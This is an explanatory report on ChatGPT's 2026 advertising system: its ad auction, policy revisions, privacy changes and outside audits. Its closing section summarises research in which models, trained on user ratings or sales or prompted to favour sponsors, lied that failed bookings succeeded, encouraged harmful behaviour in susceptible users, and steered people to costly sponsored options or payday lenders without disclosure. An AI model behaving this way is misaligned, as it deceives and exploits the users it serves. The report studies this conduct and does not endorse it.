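The tent shop wins, even though the insurer bid more. It pays about $3.33 a click (3.00 ÷ 0.9), just enough to match the insurer's score. If it had bid $10, it would still have paid $3.33. An advertiser therefore does best by bidding what a click is worth to it, because a higher bid risks winning at a loss and a lower one risks missing a profitable ad.

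Relevance weighting reduces the advantage of a higher bid but doesn't eliminate it. If the insurer bid $6.50, its score would be 3.90, and it would win with the least relevant of the three ads. In February OpenAI told users that when several advertisers competed, it would first show the one most relevant to their chat. By May, according to Qiu and Mei, its documentation for advertisers described the weighted auction, in which the most relevant ad can lose. The five principles don't rule this out. Relevance is also hard to judge. In August MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ads were getting clicks at a reasonable rate but that problems arose after users clicked.

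### What the separation prevents

As OpenAI describes the system, a tent shop cannot pay for a favorable mention in ChatGPT's packing list, because the shop's bid never reaches the model that writes the list. Asad Awan, an OpenAI advertising executive, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

Outsiders can see part of this separation in the data that ChatGPT sends to a web browser. According to a technical study summarised by AI Beat (2026), ads arrive in the same stream as the answer's text, but as distinct objects with their own structure. This supports OpenAI's claim that it keeps ads apart from answers on the screen, though browser data can't show how OpenAI produced either one.

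The separation of the ad auction from the answering model shares an advantage with Google's ban on selling unpaid positions. To break the separation, engineers would have to connect the two systems, and that would leave traces in code that many employees could find. Nobody could do it by accident or in steps as small as making an ad label slightly paler.

### What the separation leaves open

Information still flows from the answer to the ads, because the ad system reads the conversation, which presumably includes ChatGPT's replies. Suppose the packing list mentions travel insurance, and this raises the insurer's relevance from 0.6 to 0.9. The insurer's score becomes 4.50, so it beats the tent shop and pays 3.60 ÷ 0.9, or $4.00 a click. OpenAI earns 20% more per click because of something ChatGPT wrote, although no advertiser influenced the answer.

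One such answer is harmless, and suggesting insurance may be good advice. The risk comes from training. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT that users like equally, and one steers 12% of conversations towards something to buy while the other steers 10%. Choosing the first gives OpenAI a fifth more conversations in which to sell an ad. If staff chose it for the revenue, they would break the promise to optimise answers for "what's most helpful to you", even though the two systems would still be separate. The HH version of GPT-4o reached users in a similar way, by winning an A/B test.

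No public evidence shows that OpenAI selects models for ad revenue. But Qiu and Mei consider separate, labelled ads the easiest form of commercial influence to observe, and think changes in framing or in people's later behaviour are much harder to observe. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes a similar point about training, which users cannot audit. It suggests regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align models. OpenAI's technical account describes the separation of services, models and code, which isn't the same as separating staff. In a job advertisement, OpenAI asks engineers who build ad formats to "partner closely with Product, Design, and Research". "Research" may refer only to research on ad designs, so this is weak evidence that people who train ChatGPT also work on advertising.

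Personalisation raises a different problem because OpenAI can match ads to a user's past chats and past interactions with ads, depending on the user's settings. Advertisers don't see the chats, so this is compatible with the privacy principle. But the January announcement restricted only where ads could appear, not which earlier conversations OpenAI could use to choose them. A loan ad based on yesterday's chat about money troubles could therefore get around the placement restriction and still be consistent with all five principles. Users can prevent this by turning personalisation off, if they know about the setting.

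OpenAI also wants people to be able to talk to ads. In January Simo wrote that users might soon be able to ask an ad the questions they need answered before buying. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as agents sponsored by businesses that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Users might well prefer this to searching a company's website. But the promise of independence covers "the answers ChatGPT gives you", and a sponsored agent answers on behalf of a business. The click marks the boundary between the two, but after it the user is still typing questions and reading fluent replies. The Next Web (2026) wrote of an earlier plan for conversational ads that the format could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried.

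More changes to the format are coming. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. A native ad matches the form of the content around it. In AI Ad Economy's interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, a member of OpenAI's ads staff had already said the company wanted ads to be "very native", both in the experience and in how it ranked them.

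Native ads can be clearly labelled, but the more closely an ad resembles an answer, the more users rely on the label to tell them apart. The new visual ads, announced in October, appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI said it would label them clearly and keep them separate from the image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In the same announcement, it said two outside companies, DoubleVerify and IAS, would help pilot checks on "brand suitability", meaning whether an ad appears next to content its advertiser finds acceptable. OpenAI had thus begun to arrange outside checks for advertisers, while users still had to rely on its assurance that answers were independent.

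### Shopping commissions and agents that buy

The principles cover ads and advertisers, but an assistant can make money from a purchase without showing an ad. Qiu and Mei list two OpenAI projects that could make this important: Instant Checkout, for buying things inside ChatGPT, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, part of OpenAI's infrastructure for purchases by AI agents.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to buy a coffee machine for about $300, and two models suit them equally well. One seller pays the assistant's owner a 2% commission, about $6, and the other pays 6%, about $18. If the company favours the second seller, no advertiser has paid for a placement, so there is no ad to label.

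The principles as first stated do not mention commissions or agents that buy things on a user's behalf. OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for what is most helpful is broad enough to cover a recommendation influenced by commission. It is less clear whether the promise covers an agent that places the order, since that is an action rather than an answer. Perplexity, a rival, has a more specific rule. Qiu and Mei report that, according to its help page, an algorithm ranks product listings and advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

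This gap could matter more if people delegate more to agents. In *Wait, Chat Is Dead?*, Battelle (2026) discussed a Financial Times report in which OpenAI executives described replacing the chat box with a personal agent that would act for the user, and he asked where ads would go in that product. After ChatGPT Work launched in July, he noted in *Again, What About the AI Ads?* that ChatGPT was still only a chat app on phones, so ads might stay there. But if an agent can find and buy a product without showing its user a page, a commission is a more natural source of revenue than an ad beside an answer.

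### How much money ads bring in

OpenAI expanded its ad business quickly in 2026.

| Date | Expansion | Annualised run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Test begins with logged-in US adults on the free and $8-a-month Go plans | |
| 26 March | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Over $100 million |
| 5 May | Advertisers can buy ads themselves and pay by the click | |
| 11 August | Launch in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea | |
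| 31 August | More than 40 countries and tens of thousands of advertisers | $1 billion |
| October | 89 countries | |
| Before the holiday season | | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | | $3 billion |

Run rates are easy to misread. Axios wrote that OpenAI had earned more than $100 million within six weeks of starting its US pilot, but a run rate of $100 million a year amounts to less than $12 million in six weeks. Friar linked the latest figure to the Cyber Monday spike, and EconoTimes noted that nobody yet knew whether the higher pace would last.

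If the run rate rose fairly smoothly between the reported points, ads will bring in roughly $700 million to $900 million this year, a little over 2% of the $35 billion in revenue OpenAI projects for 2026. Comparing the $3 billion run rate with that projection would overstate the share at almost 9%.

It would also be far below a target OpenAI reportedly gave investors. According to Tokenfeed, a minor news site, OpenAI expected $2.4 billion from ads in 2026 and $11 billion in 2027. The December run rate exceeds $2.4 billion, so whether OpenAI met the 2026 figure depends on whether that figure referred to the full year's revenue or the annualized pace at year's end. Battelle gives a target of $100 billion for 2030.

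OpenAI also has ad space in ChatGPT that it hasn't sold. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had signed deals with two companies whose software advertisers use to buy ads across many sites. OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (2026). Deals like these may be enough to fill the space if it is empty because OpenAI has too few advertisers. But if the reason is that most conversations have nothing to do with buying, OpenAI would gain more by turning conversations toward purchases.

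### Trust and subscriptions as safeguards

OpenAI argues that it has strong business reasons to keep its promises. It calls users' trust its "North Star", and Digiday reported that the company has said explicitly that the whole effort depends on not damaging trust in ChatGPT. People come to ChatGPT for advice, and that advice is of little use to them if they suspect someone else has paid for it. In August OpenAI said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience, which it doesn't publish, had remained strong as ads spread to more countries.

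OpenAI's other safeguard is that most of its revenue comes from sources other than ads. In January it said its long-term focus was still on products that people and businesses value enough to pay for. The figures support this argument for now. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year. Even at the $3 billion run rate, ads bring in about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, though that average includes people who never see ads. Losing one Plus subscriber therefore costs OpenAI about as much revenue as it earns from ads on 100 average users. If subscribers use the same models as free users, a commercial bias in those models would put subscription revenue at risk for a much smaller gain from ads.

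CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that ads bring in a second customer, the advertiser, who is "the one with the real money". That describes Google and Meta well, but not yet OpenAI, which gets only a small share of its 2026 revenue from advertisers. OpenAI's good behaviour this year is therefore limited evidence of how it would act if it depended on ad revenue.

Meeting the 2030 target would create that dependence. Ad revenue of $100 billion would be almost three times the total revenue OpenAI expects in 2026, and more than 30 times the December run rate. It would come to about $83 a year for each of today's 1.2 billion weekly users, up from $2.50. The number of users can't grow thirtyfold, because that would exceed the world's population. Most of the increase would have to come from more conversations per user, a higher ad load and higher prices per ad. OpenAI's ban on optimising for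 time spent does little to limit these.

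## How ChatGPT's advertising rules changed during 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, the same week the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. She had spent two years helping shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. In an essay for the New York Times, which DT Next reprinted, she predicted that OpenAI would gradually weaken its rules because of ads, as Facebook had.

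Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ad revenue can help people who could never afford a $200 monthly subscription, and she did not consider ads unethical. But she worried about using people's conversations to sell to them. For years people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She argued that ads built on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent, and that using conversations this way needed binding outside oversight.

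She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig's main evidence was Facebook, which abolished its user votes and made private information public. The FTC's complaint supports her point about privacy, but the votes are a weaker precedent because they never had much power. She also suspected that the erosion had already begun at OpenAI, citing reports that it optimised for daily active users. The GPT-4o episode supports that suspicion, but it happened before ChatGPT carried ads.

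OpenAI came closest to publicly addressing whether its rules would last on 26 March, when it announced its first ad pilots outside the United States. It wrote that its "core principles remain the same", that few people were dismissing the ads and that the ads were becoming more relevant. Those user results don't show whether the rules would last. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* pointed to added pressure from the public share sale that observers expected later in the year, because new shareholders would want fast growth.

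### Seven revisions in eight months

OpenAI published detailed rules for ads in March and had revised them seven times by 20 November. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) ends with a dated changelog, which outsiders can use to check Hitzig's prediction. The table starts with the launch announcement, and its last column is a judgement about each change, not OpenAI's description.

| Version | What OpenAI did | Effect |
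|---|---|---|
| Launch, 9 February | Kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | Starting point |
| 1.0, March | Published its first ad policies | Starting point in detail |
| 1.1, April | Ended the default block on ads in medical, legal and financial advice | Loosened |
| 1.2, May | Explained how it reviews ads and what happens to those that fail | Clarified |
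| 1.3, July | Added standards for advertisers and spelled out which health and financial ads it accepts, and where | Partly tightened, partly clarified |
| 1.4, August | Explained its position on housing and job listings | Clarified |
| 1.5, August | Permitted ads for legal services in the United States | Loosened |
| 1.6, September | Stated its right to refuse ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position | Clarified OpenAI's own powers |
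| 1.7, November | Gave more detail on placement and on advertisers | Clarified |

The changelog leaves out one large change, the decision to admit some health and financial advertisers. At launch OpenAI also excluded health, financial, dating and political advertisers "at this time", according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. By July it was accepting some in the health and financial categories. The entry for version 1.3 mentions only clarifying which categories and markets were eligible. OpenAI may have let some of these advertisers in as early as March, but the changelog doesn't show when the exclusion ended.

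### The end of the default block

Version 1.1 is the most important revision because it changed which conversations are kept free of ads. In February, OpenAI kept ads away from whole topics. Under the rules in place since April, medical, legal and financial advice is "no longer categorically blocked from ads by default", though sensitive conversations are still off limits. OpenAI called this "a more precise approach".

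Under the current rules, OpenAI decides whether to show an ad by considering a conversation's subject, whether that subject is central, and whether the person has disclosed a sensitive situation. An ad may still appear after a passing mention of illness, and it may be blocked even if the person calls their question educational or fictional. The invented questions below show how the two approaches would probably differ.

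| Question | February announcement | November policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which hay fever tablets are least likely to make me sleepy? | No ads, because the topic is health | Probably eligible |
| Is a fixed or a variable mortgage cheaper? | No ads, because finance is a regulated topic | Probably eligible |
| I've missed three mortgage payments. Will I lose my house? | No ads | No ads, because of serious financial hardship |
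| How does the US Senate pass a budget? | No ads, because the topic is politics | Possibly eligible, since the rule now lists advocacy and campaigning |

The new approach has an advantage over banning ads on a whole topic. A ban applies equally to someone who has just received a cancer diagnosis and someone asking about hay fever tablets, even though an ad for the tablets is unlikely to harm the second person. But people who ask about mortgages and medicines are often about to spend money, so their questions are valuable to advertisers. Opening these conversations to ads increases the number of ads ChatGPT could show.

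A narrower rule also depends more on OpenAI's system recognising distress. If people had ten million sensitive conversations in a day and the system recognised 99% of them, ads could appear in the other 100,000. A topic-wide ban would keep ads out of many of these, because software can identify a conversation about debt more easily than it can tell whether the person is desperate. OpenAI's policy gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many sensitive conversations the system misses.

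The April change is a clear case of narrowing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported in August that OpenAI had updated its launch announcement three times without correcting the sentence about sensitive or regulated topics. Anyone who read only the announcement would think OpenAI still kept ads away from health topics. OpenAI didn't hide the change, though. The changelog describes it plainly, and the sentence in the announcement begins with "During our test".

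### Who can buy ads, and what OpenAI still refuses

OpenAI now approves health advertisers in the United States case by case, for products such as health insurance, dental care, supplements, medical tests and hospital services. Approved financial advertisers can promote credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and brokerages. OpenAI generally refuses both kinds of advertiser outside the United States.

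OpenAI soon allowed ads for legal services too. On 12 August Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI did not allow ads for legal advice. By the end of the month, version 1.5 of the advertising rules permitted them from licensed professionals in the United States, including immigration and personal injury lawyers. OpenAI still bars ads from conversations that reveal "urgent legal jeopardy". An immigration lawyer can advertise beside a general question about visas, but not beside a message from someone who says they face deportation next week. Many questions will fall between these two cases.

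Together, these changes mean that when someone asks ChatGPT which loan to take, a lender can now advertise in the conversation. In February, OpenAI ruled out both ads in such conversations and ads from lenders. The answer above the ad is still supposed to be independent, but OpenAI now has to keep that promise while a lender whose interests may conflict with the user's is paying to appear below it.

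OpenAI still refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair, experimental treatments and health products that prey on body image or distress. These businesses sell to people who are easy to exploit, so refusing their ads protects users and probably costs OpenAI revenue.

OpenAI's ban on political ads covers candidates, elections, public policy and contested social issues. The company also refuses public service announcements from government bodies. The ban stayed in place through the US midterm elections of November 2026, when campaigns had plenty of money to spend on ads, so it may well have cost OpenAI revenue. However, political ads also bring controversy that a new advertising business would want to avoid.

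The ban on ads in sensitive personal conversations is also still in place. It covers grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing, suicide or self-harm, and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. People who depend on ChatGPT emotionally probably use it a lot, so following this rule means giving up ads in some very long and frequent conversations. Nobody outside the company has shown how often ads stay out of sensitive conversations.

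### The privacy policy of 30 April

OpenAI updated its US privacy policy on 30 April 2026, with changes relevant to its principle of conversation privacy. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had stated in binding legal language that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners.

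Purchase data helps advertisers see whether their ads work. If someone clicks an ad for a tent and buys the tent, the shop can report the sale to OpenAI. The privacy principle restricts only what OpenAI gives advertisers, so it doesn't prevent OpenAI from learning more about what its users buy.

OpenAI shares information with marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites. According to an OpenAI help page, this can include a cookie ID, an IP address, or a hash of someone's email address or phone number. A hash is a string of numbers and letters calculated from the original. The same email address always produces the same hash, so a partner that already has the address can recognise the person. OpenAI also shares facts such as whether someone has signed up for the free version or visited a page about a particular product. An advertising platform can use this information to find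 a free ChatGPT user and show them an ad for a paid plan.

OpenAI acknowledges that this sharing counts as "targeted advertising" under some US state laws and says users may opt out. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* compared the old and new policies and found that the biggest change concerned sharing data for marketing. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written comparison, reports that the old policy said OpenAI did not engage in targeted advertising. If that is correct, OpenAI dropped that statement less than three months after its first ads appeared.

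That doesn't break the conversation privacy principle. OpenAI's help page describes sharing identifiers and account information, not chats, and the purpose is to advertise OpenAI, not to sell data. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI updates U.S. privacy policy to formalize data-sharing with advertisers* (2026) describes a shift from the promise never to sell users' data, but also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Adweek that "nothing about our policy" of keeping conversations from advertisers had changed. The principle protects conversations much better than it protects the fact that someone uses ChatGPT, so it isn't a general promise of privacy.

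According to The Keyword (2026), OpenAI also turned on marketing cookies by default for free users, who have to turn them off in settings if they don't want them, while Plus and Enterprise subscribers are exempt.

OpenAI may have since narrowed the data it uses to choose ads. In February it said it matched ads to users' past chats as well as to the current conversation. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by the end of August, OpenAI was choosing ads by the topic of the current conversation and not from past chats or memories. If this applies in every country and under all settings, OpenAI no longer uses sensitive chats to choose later ads, but it may apply only in some markets.

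### What outsiders have measured

*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports the largest published test of how often ChatGPT shows ads on commercial questions. SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking search results and ads, ran the test. It collected answers to 50,006 prompts in the United States on 23 July, with about 2,500 prompts on each of 20 subjects. ChatGPT showed ads on 12,974 of the prompts, or 25.94%. Every ad appeared below the answer and contained a single offer.

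ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, or roughly 700 of them. In a separate test of Google's AI Mode, SE Ranking had found ads on only 2.64% of healthcare queries. The comparison is loose, because SE Ranking chose queries likely to trigger Google ads and ran the tests 23 days apart.

The healthcare figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules. As Search Engine Journal pointed out, SE Ranking did not publish its prompts, and it tested commercial questions it had classed as healthcare, not people's accounts of their own illnesses. OpenAI's current policy permits ads on many such questions. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the February statement that ads would not appear near health topics, which suggests the April change had a large practical effect.

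The figures on politics need the same caution, because they show poor ad matching rather than political advertising. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.76% of prompts in the "News & Politics" category, but many of these prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct mail company. More than half of the ads in that category were no more related to their prompt than to a random one.

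SE Ranking also checked whether paying for an ad got a company into the answer. Deda reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of the answers with ads and mentioned the brand in 4.44%, so advertising clearly doesn't get a company mentioned routinely. The test can't rule out a smaller effect, because that would require knowing how often ChatGPT mentions the same brands when they aren't advertising. If that figure were 4%, for example, ads might be slightly increasing mentions.

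*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large academic analysis of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

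Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing one were 2% lower for each additional $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 18% over a $10,000 difference. The researchers found no statistically significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

This study can't explain the income gap. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, or the simulated accounts may have had different kinds of conversations, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI deliberately shows more ads to poorer people. The study also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as SE Ranking also observed.

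The two studies also suggest that how often ads appear depends heavily on the subject. The academic researchers collected about 28 ads per thousand conversations, while SE Ranking found about 259 per thousand commercial prompts. They used different accounts and methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But if commercial conversations carry several times as many ads as ordinary ones, OpenAI has a strong financial reason to want more commercial conversations.

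Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, examined what 20 chatbot websites send to other companies. They entered "pregnancy test near me" into each chatbot and searched the traffic leaving the browser for the prompt, the reply, names, email addresses and identifiers, including encoded and hashed versions. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable conversation text to a Microsoft service that records what people do on a website.

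ChatGPT did better than those three. Jazlan and colleagues saw it send outside companies a chat identifier, but not the prompt or keywords from the prompt. The identifier doesn't reveal what someone wrote, but it can let the recipient link several pieces of information to the same conversation. They found no such exposure in ChatGPT's private mode.

These results support OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private, but only within what a browser test can detect. The researchers tested one prompt on each website, did not test phone apps, and took their measurements before the April privacy update. They also couldn't see what happens to data after it reaches OpenAI's servers, including some analytics data that ChatGPT's website sent to OpenAI's own address.

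### Where each principle stood by December

OpenAI has not announced a change to the wording of any of its five principles. Outsiders can verify its compliance with some of them more fully than with others.

| Principle | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Not checkable | OpenAI has never said what kind of advertising would fail to support its mission |
| Answer independence | Unchanged on display; otherwise not checkable | Two outside studies found ads separate from answers, but neither could test for a subtle influence on the answers |
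| Conversation privacy | Unchanged, though OpenAI narrowed the privacy protections around it | Researchers did not see ChatGPT send prompt text to outside companies, but OpenAI now shares identifiers with marketing partners |
| Choice and control | Unchanged, with a weaker default | Users can still avoid ads and change their settings, but free users must opt out of marketing cookies |
| Long-term value | Not checkable | OpenAI publishes neither its internal goals nor the decisions in which trust and revenue conflicted |

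The rule that OpenAI most clearly narrowed was therefore outside the five principles, and the company had said at launch that it expected to expand. A company new to advertising could sensibly begin with ads for groceries and holidays, build a system for checking licences, and then admit banks and dentists, so the April change may have been part of the plan. Hitzig's essay concerned the principles themselves, so the change doesn't show that she mistook a cautious start for a permanent commitment. OpenAI has mostly kept to the parts of those principles that outsiders can see.

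The timing fits either explanation. By April OpenAI had tested ads for about two months, which may have been long enough to learn that a topic-wide ban was too crude. It had also just passed a $100 million run rate and was preparing to enter new countries, so it had good reason to want more places to put ads.

A company that was only learning from experience would probably also find that it had opened some areas too soon, and close them again. The changelog lists no topic or type of advertiser that OpenAI stopped accepting, although the August wording on housing and job listings may have excluded some. Seven revisions are too few to show a pattern, especially since four mainly explained existing rules.

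Hitzig was predicting what would happen once OpenAI had built its economic engine, and ads still bring in only a small share of the company's revenue. Dependence on ads is therefore less likely to have forced the April change, but this also means OpenAI gave up one of its broadest protections before it depended on the money.

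## Experiments on what models do under commercial pressure

Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI chooses ChatGPT's models for the ad revenue they bring in, but researchers can put other models under commercial pressure and measure what changes. Some have trained models on rewards that a business might use, such as approval or sales, while others have told models to favour a sponsor without training them further.

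### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), five months before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. In another, they asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Other settings covered political opinions and advice about trying something harmful for the first time.

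Language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeated the training until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model acting as a therapist encouraged users to give in to their temptations. The booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, because users couldn't see the errors and gave bad ratings when it admitted them.

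In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapist's users so that only 2% gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users reward encouragement and the other 980 reward sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice pleases 980 people, and one that encourages everyone pleases 20. A model that can tell the groups apart pleases all 1,000. In an A/B test, it would beat the model that gives everyone sound advice by about 2%, and most testers would never see its harmful behavior.

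The safeguards worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This hardly changed the therapist's behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

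The study's main weakness is that the researchers designed its simulated vulnerable users to reward harm. It shows what this kind of training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are or how much their ratings would affect a real product. Later evidence from real users shows milder effects. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, it became more cheerful and less helpful, and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward contributed to flattery.

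User approval can be a misleading measure of an answer's quality even when users aren't unusually vulnerable. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

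Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so the experiments don't show whether people went on to damage their relationships. But they do show how ratings can rise while the quality of the advice falls, because the person rating the advice enjoys being agreed with and the other person in the quarrel doesn't rate it.

### Training on sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over an audience. A model wrote competing sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on each and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. In a version that usually worked better, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for voters and posts about news stories for social media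 users.

They then set each trained model against its original on products, candidates and stories that it hadn't seen in training. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. The table gives the results for the version trained on comments. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
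|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Populist rhetoric also increased in the campaign statements, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in the social media posts.

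The 188.6% increase in disinformation that El and Zou report in Qwen's social media posts amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 39.6%, from roughly nine pitches to 13 out of 1,024, and it gained almost no sales advantage. Competition often increased deception in these tests, but Llama's posts won more of the audience while containing less disinformation.

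The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou's main audience was described by short biographies. With a second audience, described only by facts such as age, education and income, training improved win rates at least as much on average. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18%, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average, so the finding about elections is less secure than the one about sales.

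El and Zou also showed Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This closely matches the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But neither the simulated nor the human audience received the product. In a real shop, some customers would return a case that turned out not to be silicone, and their complaints would make lying less profitable. Voters and social media users seldom get such clear evidence that a claim was false.

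When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service for customers, OpenAI's system rejected the election task as unsafe. They found no comparable barrier to training for sales or social media engagement.

### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

A company can also steer a model without training it. A travel site, for example, can rent a model from a developer and write its own system prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models in this situation. In the system prompt, they told the model that the site earned a commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but didn't require it to favour them. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. They chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that any bias for or against particular airlines would not skew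 the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a flight on a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a more expensive sponsored flight in 88% of these conversations, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them. A third test involved a user in serious financial trouble. The system prompt instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when doing so was necessary for the user's benefit.

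| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose sponsorship when raising another flight | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The models influenced customers through what they recommended, praised and left out. They didn't make false statements about the flights, so a rule against lying would have prevented almost none of this.

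Many models also treated rich and poor customers differently. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Wu and colleagues examined this with a formula for the probability of a sponsored recommendation:

P = σ(α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γrc_s)

Here c_s is the price of the sponsored flight, c_n is the price of the other flight, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter β measures how strongly the model responds to the cost to the customer, γ measures how strongly it responds to the commission, and α measures its general tendency to recommend the sponsor.

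Suppose the flights cost $1,400 and $600. The extra $800 is 20% of the wealth of someone with $4,000 but 0.4% for someone with $200,000, so the customer's side of the formula is close to zero for the richer person. At a 10% commission, the site earns $140 if either of them buys the expensive flight. Most models' recommendations changed with the customer's wealth, but they changed less, and less consistently, with the commission. Still, when a customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the more expensive one in 21% of trials on average.

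The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objected that these models had only followed instructions, which is usually good. It added that Wu and colleagues had treated the lowest price as the customer's only interest, although a wealthy traveller may reasonably pay more for a better airline. The objection about price has some force for the flights, but little for the payday loans or for customers who couldn't afford the ticket.

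The blog is also right that the experiment isn't evidence that OpenAI, Google or any other named company steers its users. Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT's ad system as separate from the model that answers. The experiment does show that a company could steer users with a few sentences in a system prompt, which they wouldn't see.

The model in these tests always worked for a booking site. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that Wadi and Ma, in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?*, varied whom an AI shopping agent worked for. People expect an airline's own chatbot to promote its flights, but they have good reason to expect loyalty from an agent they asked to shop for them.

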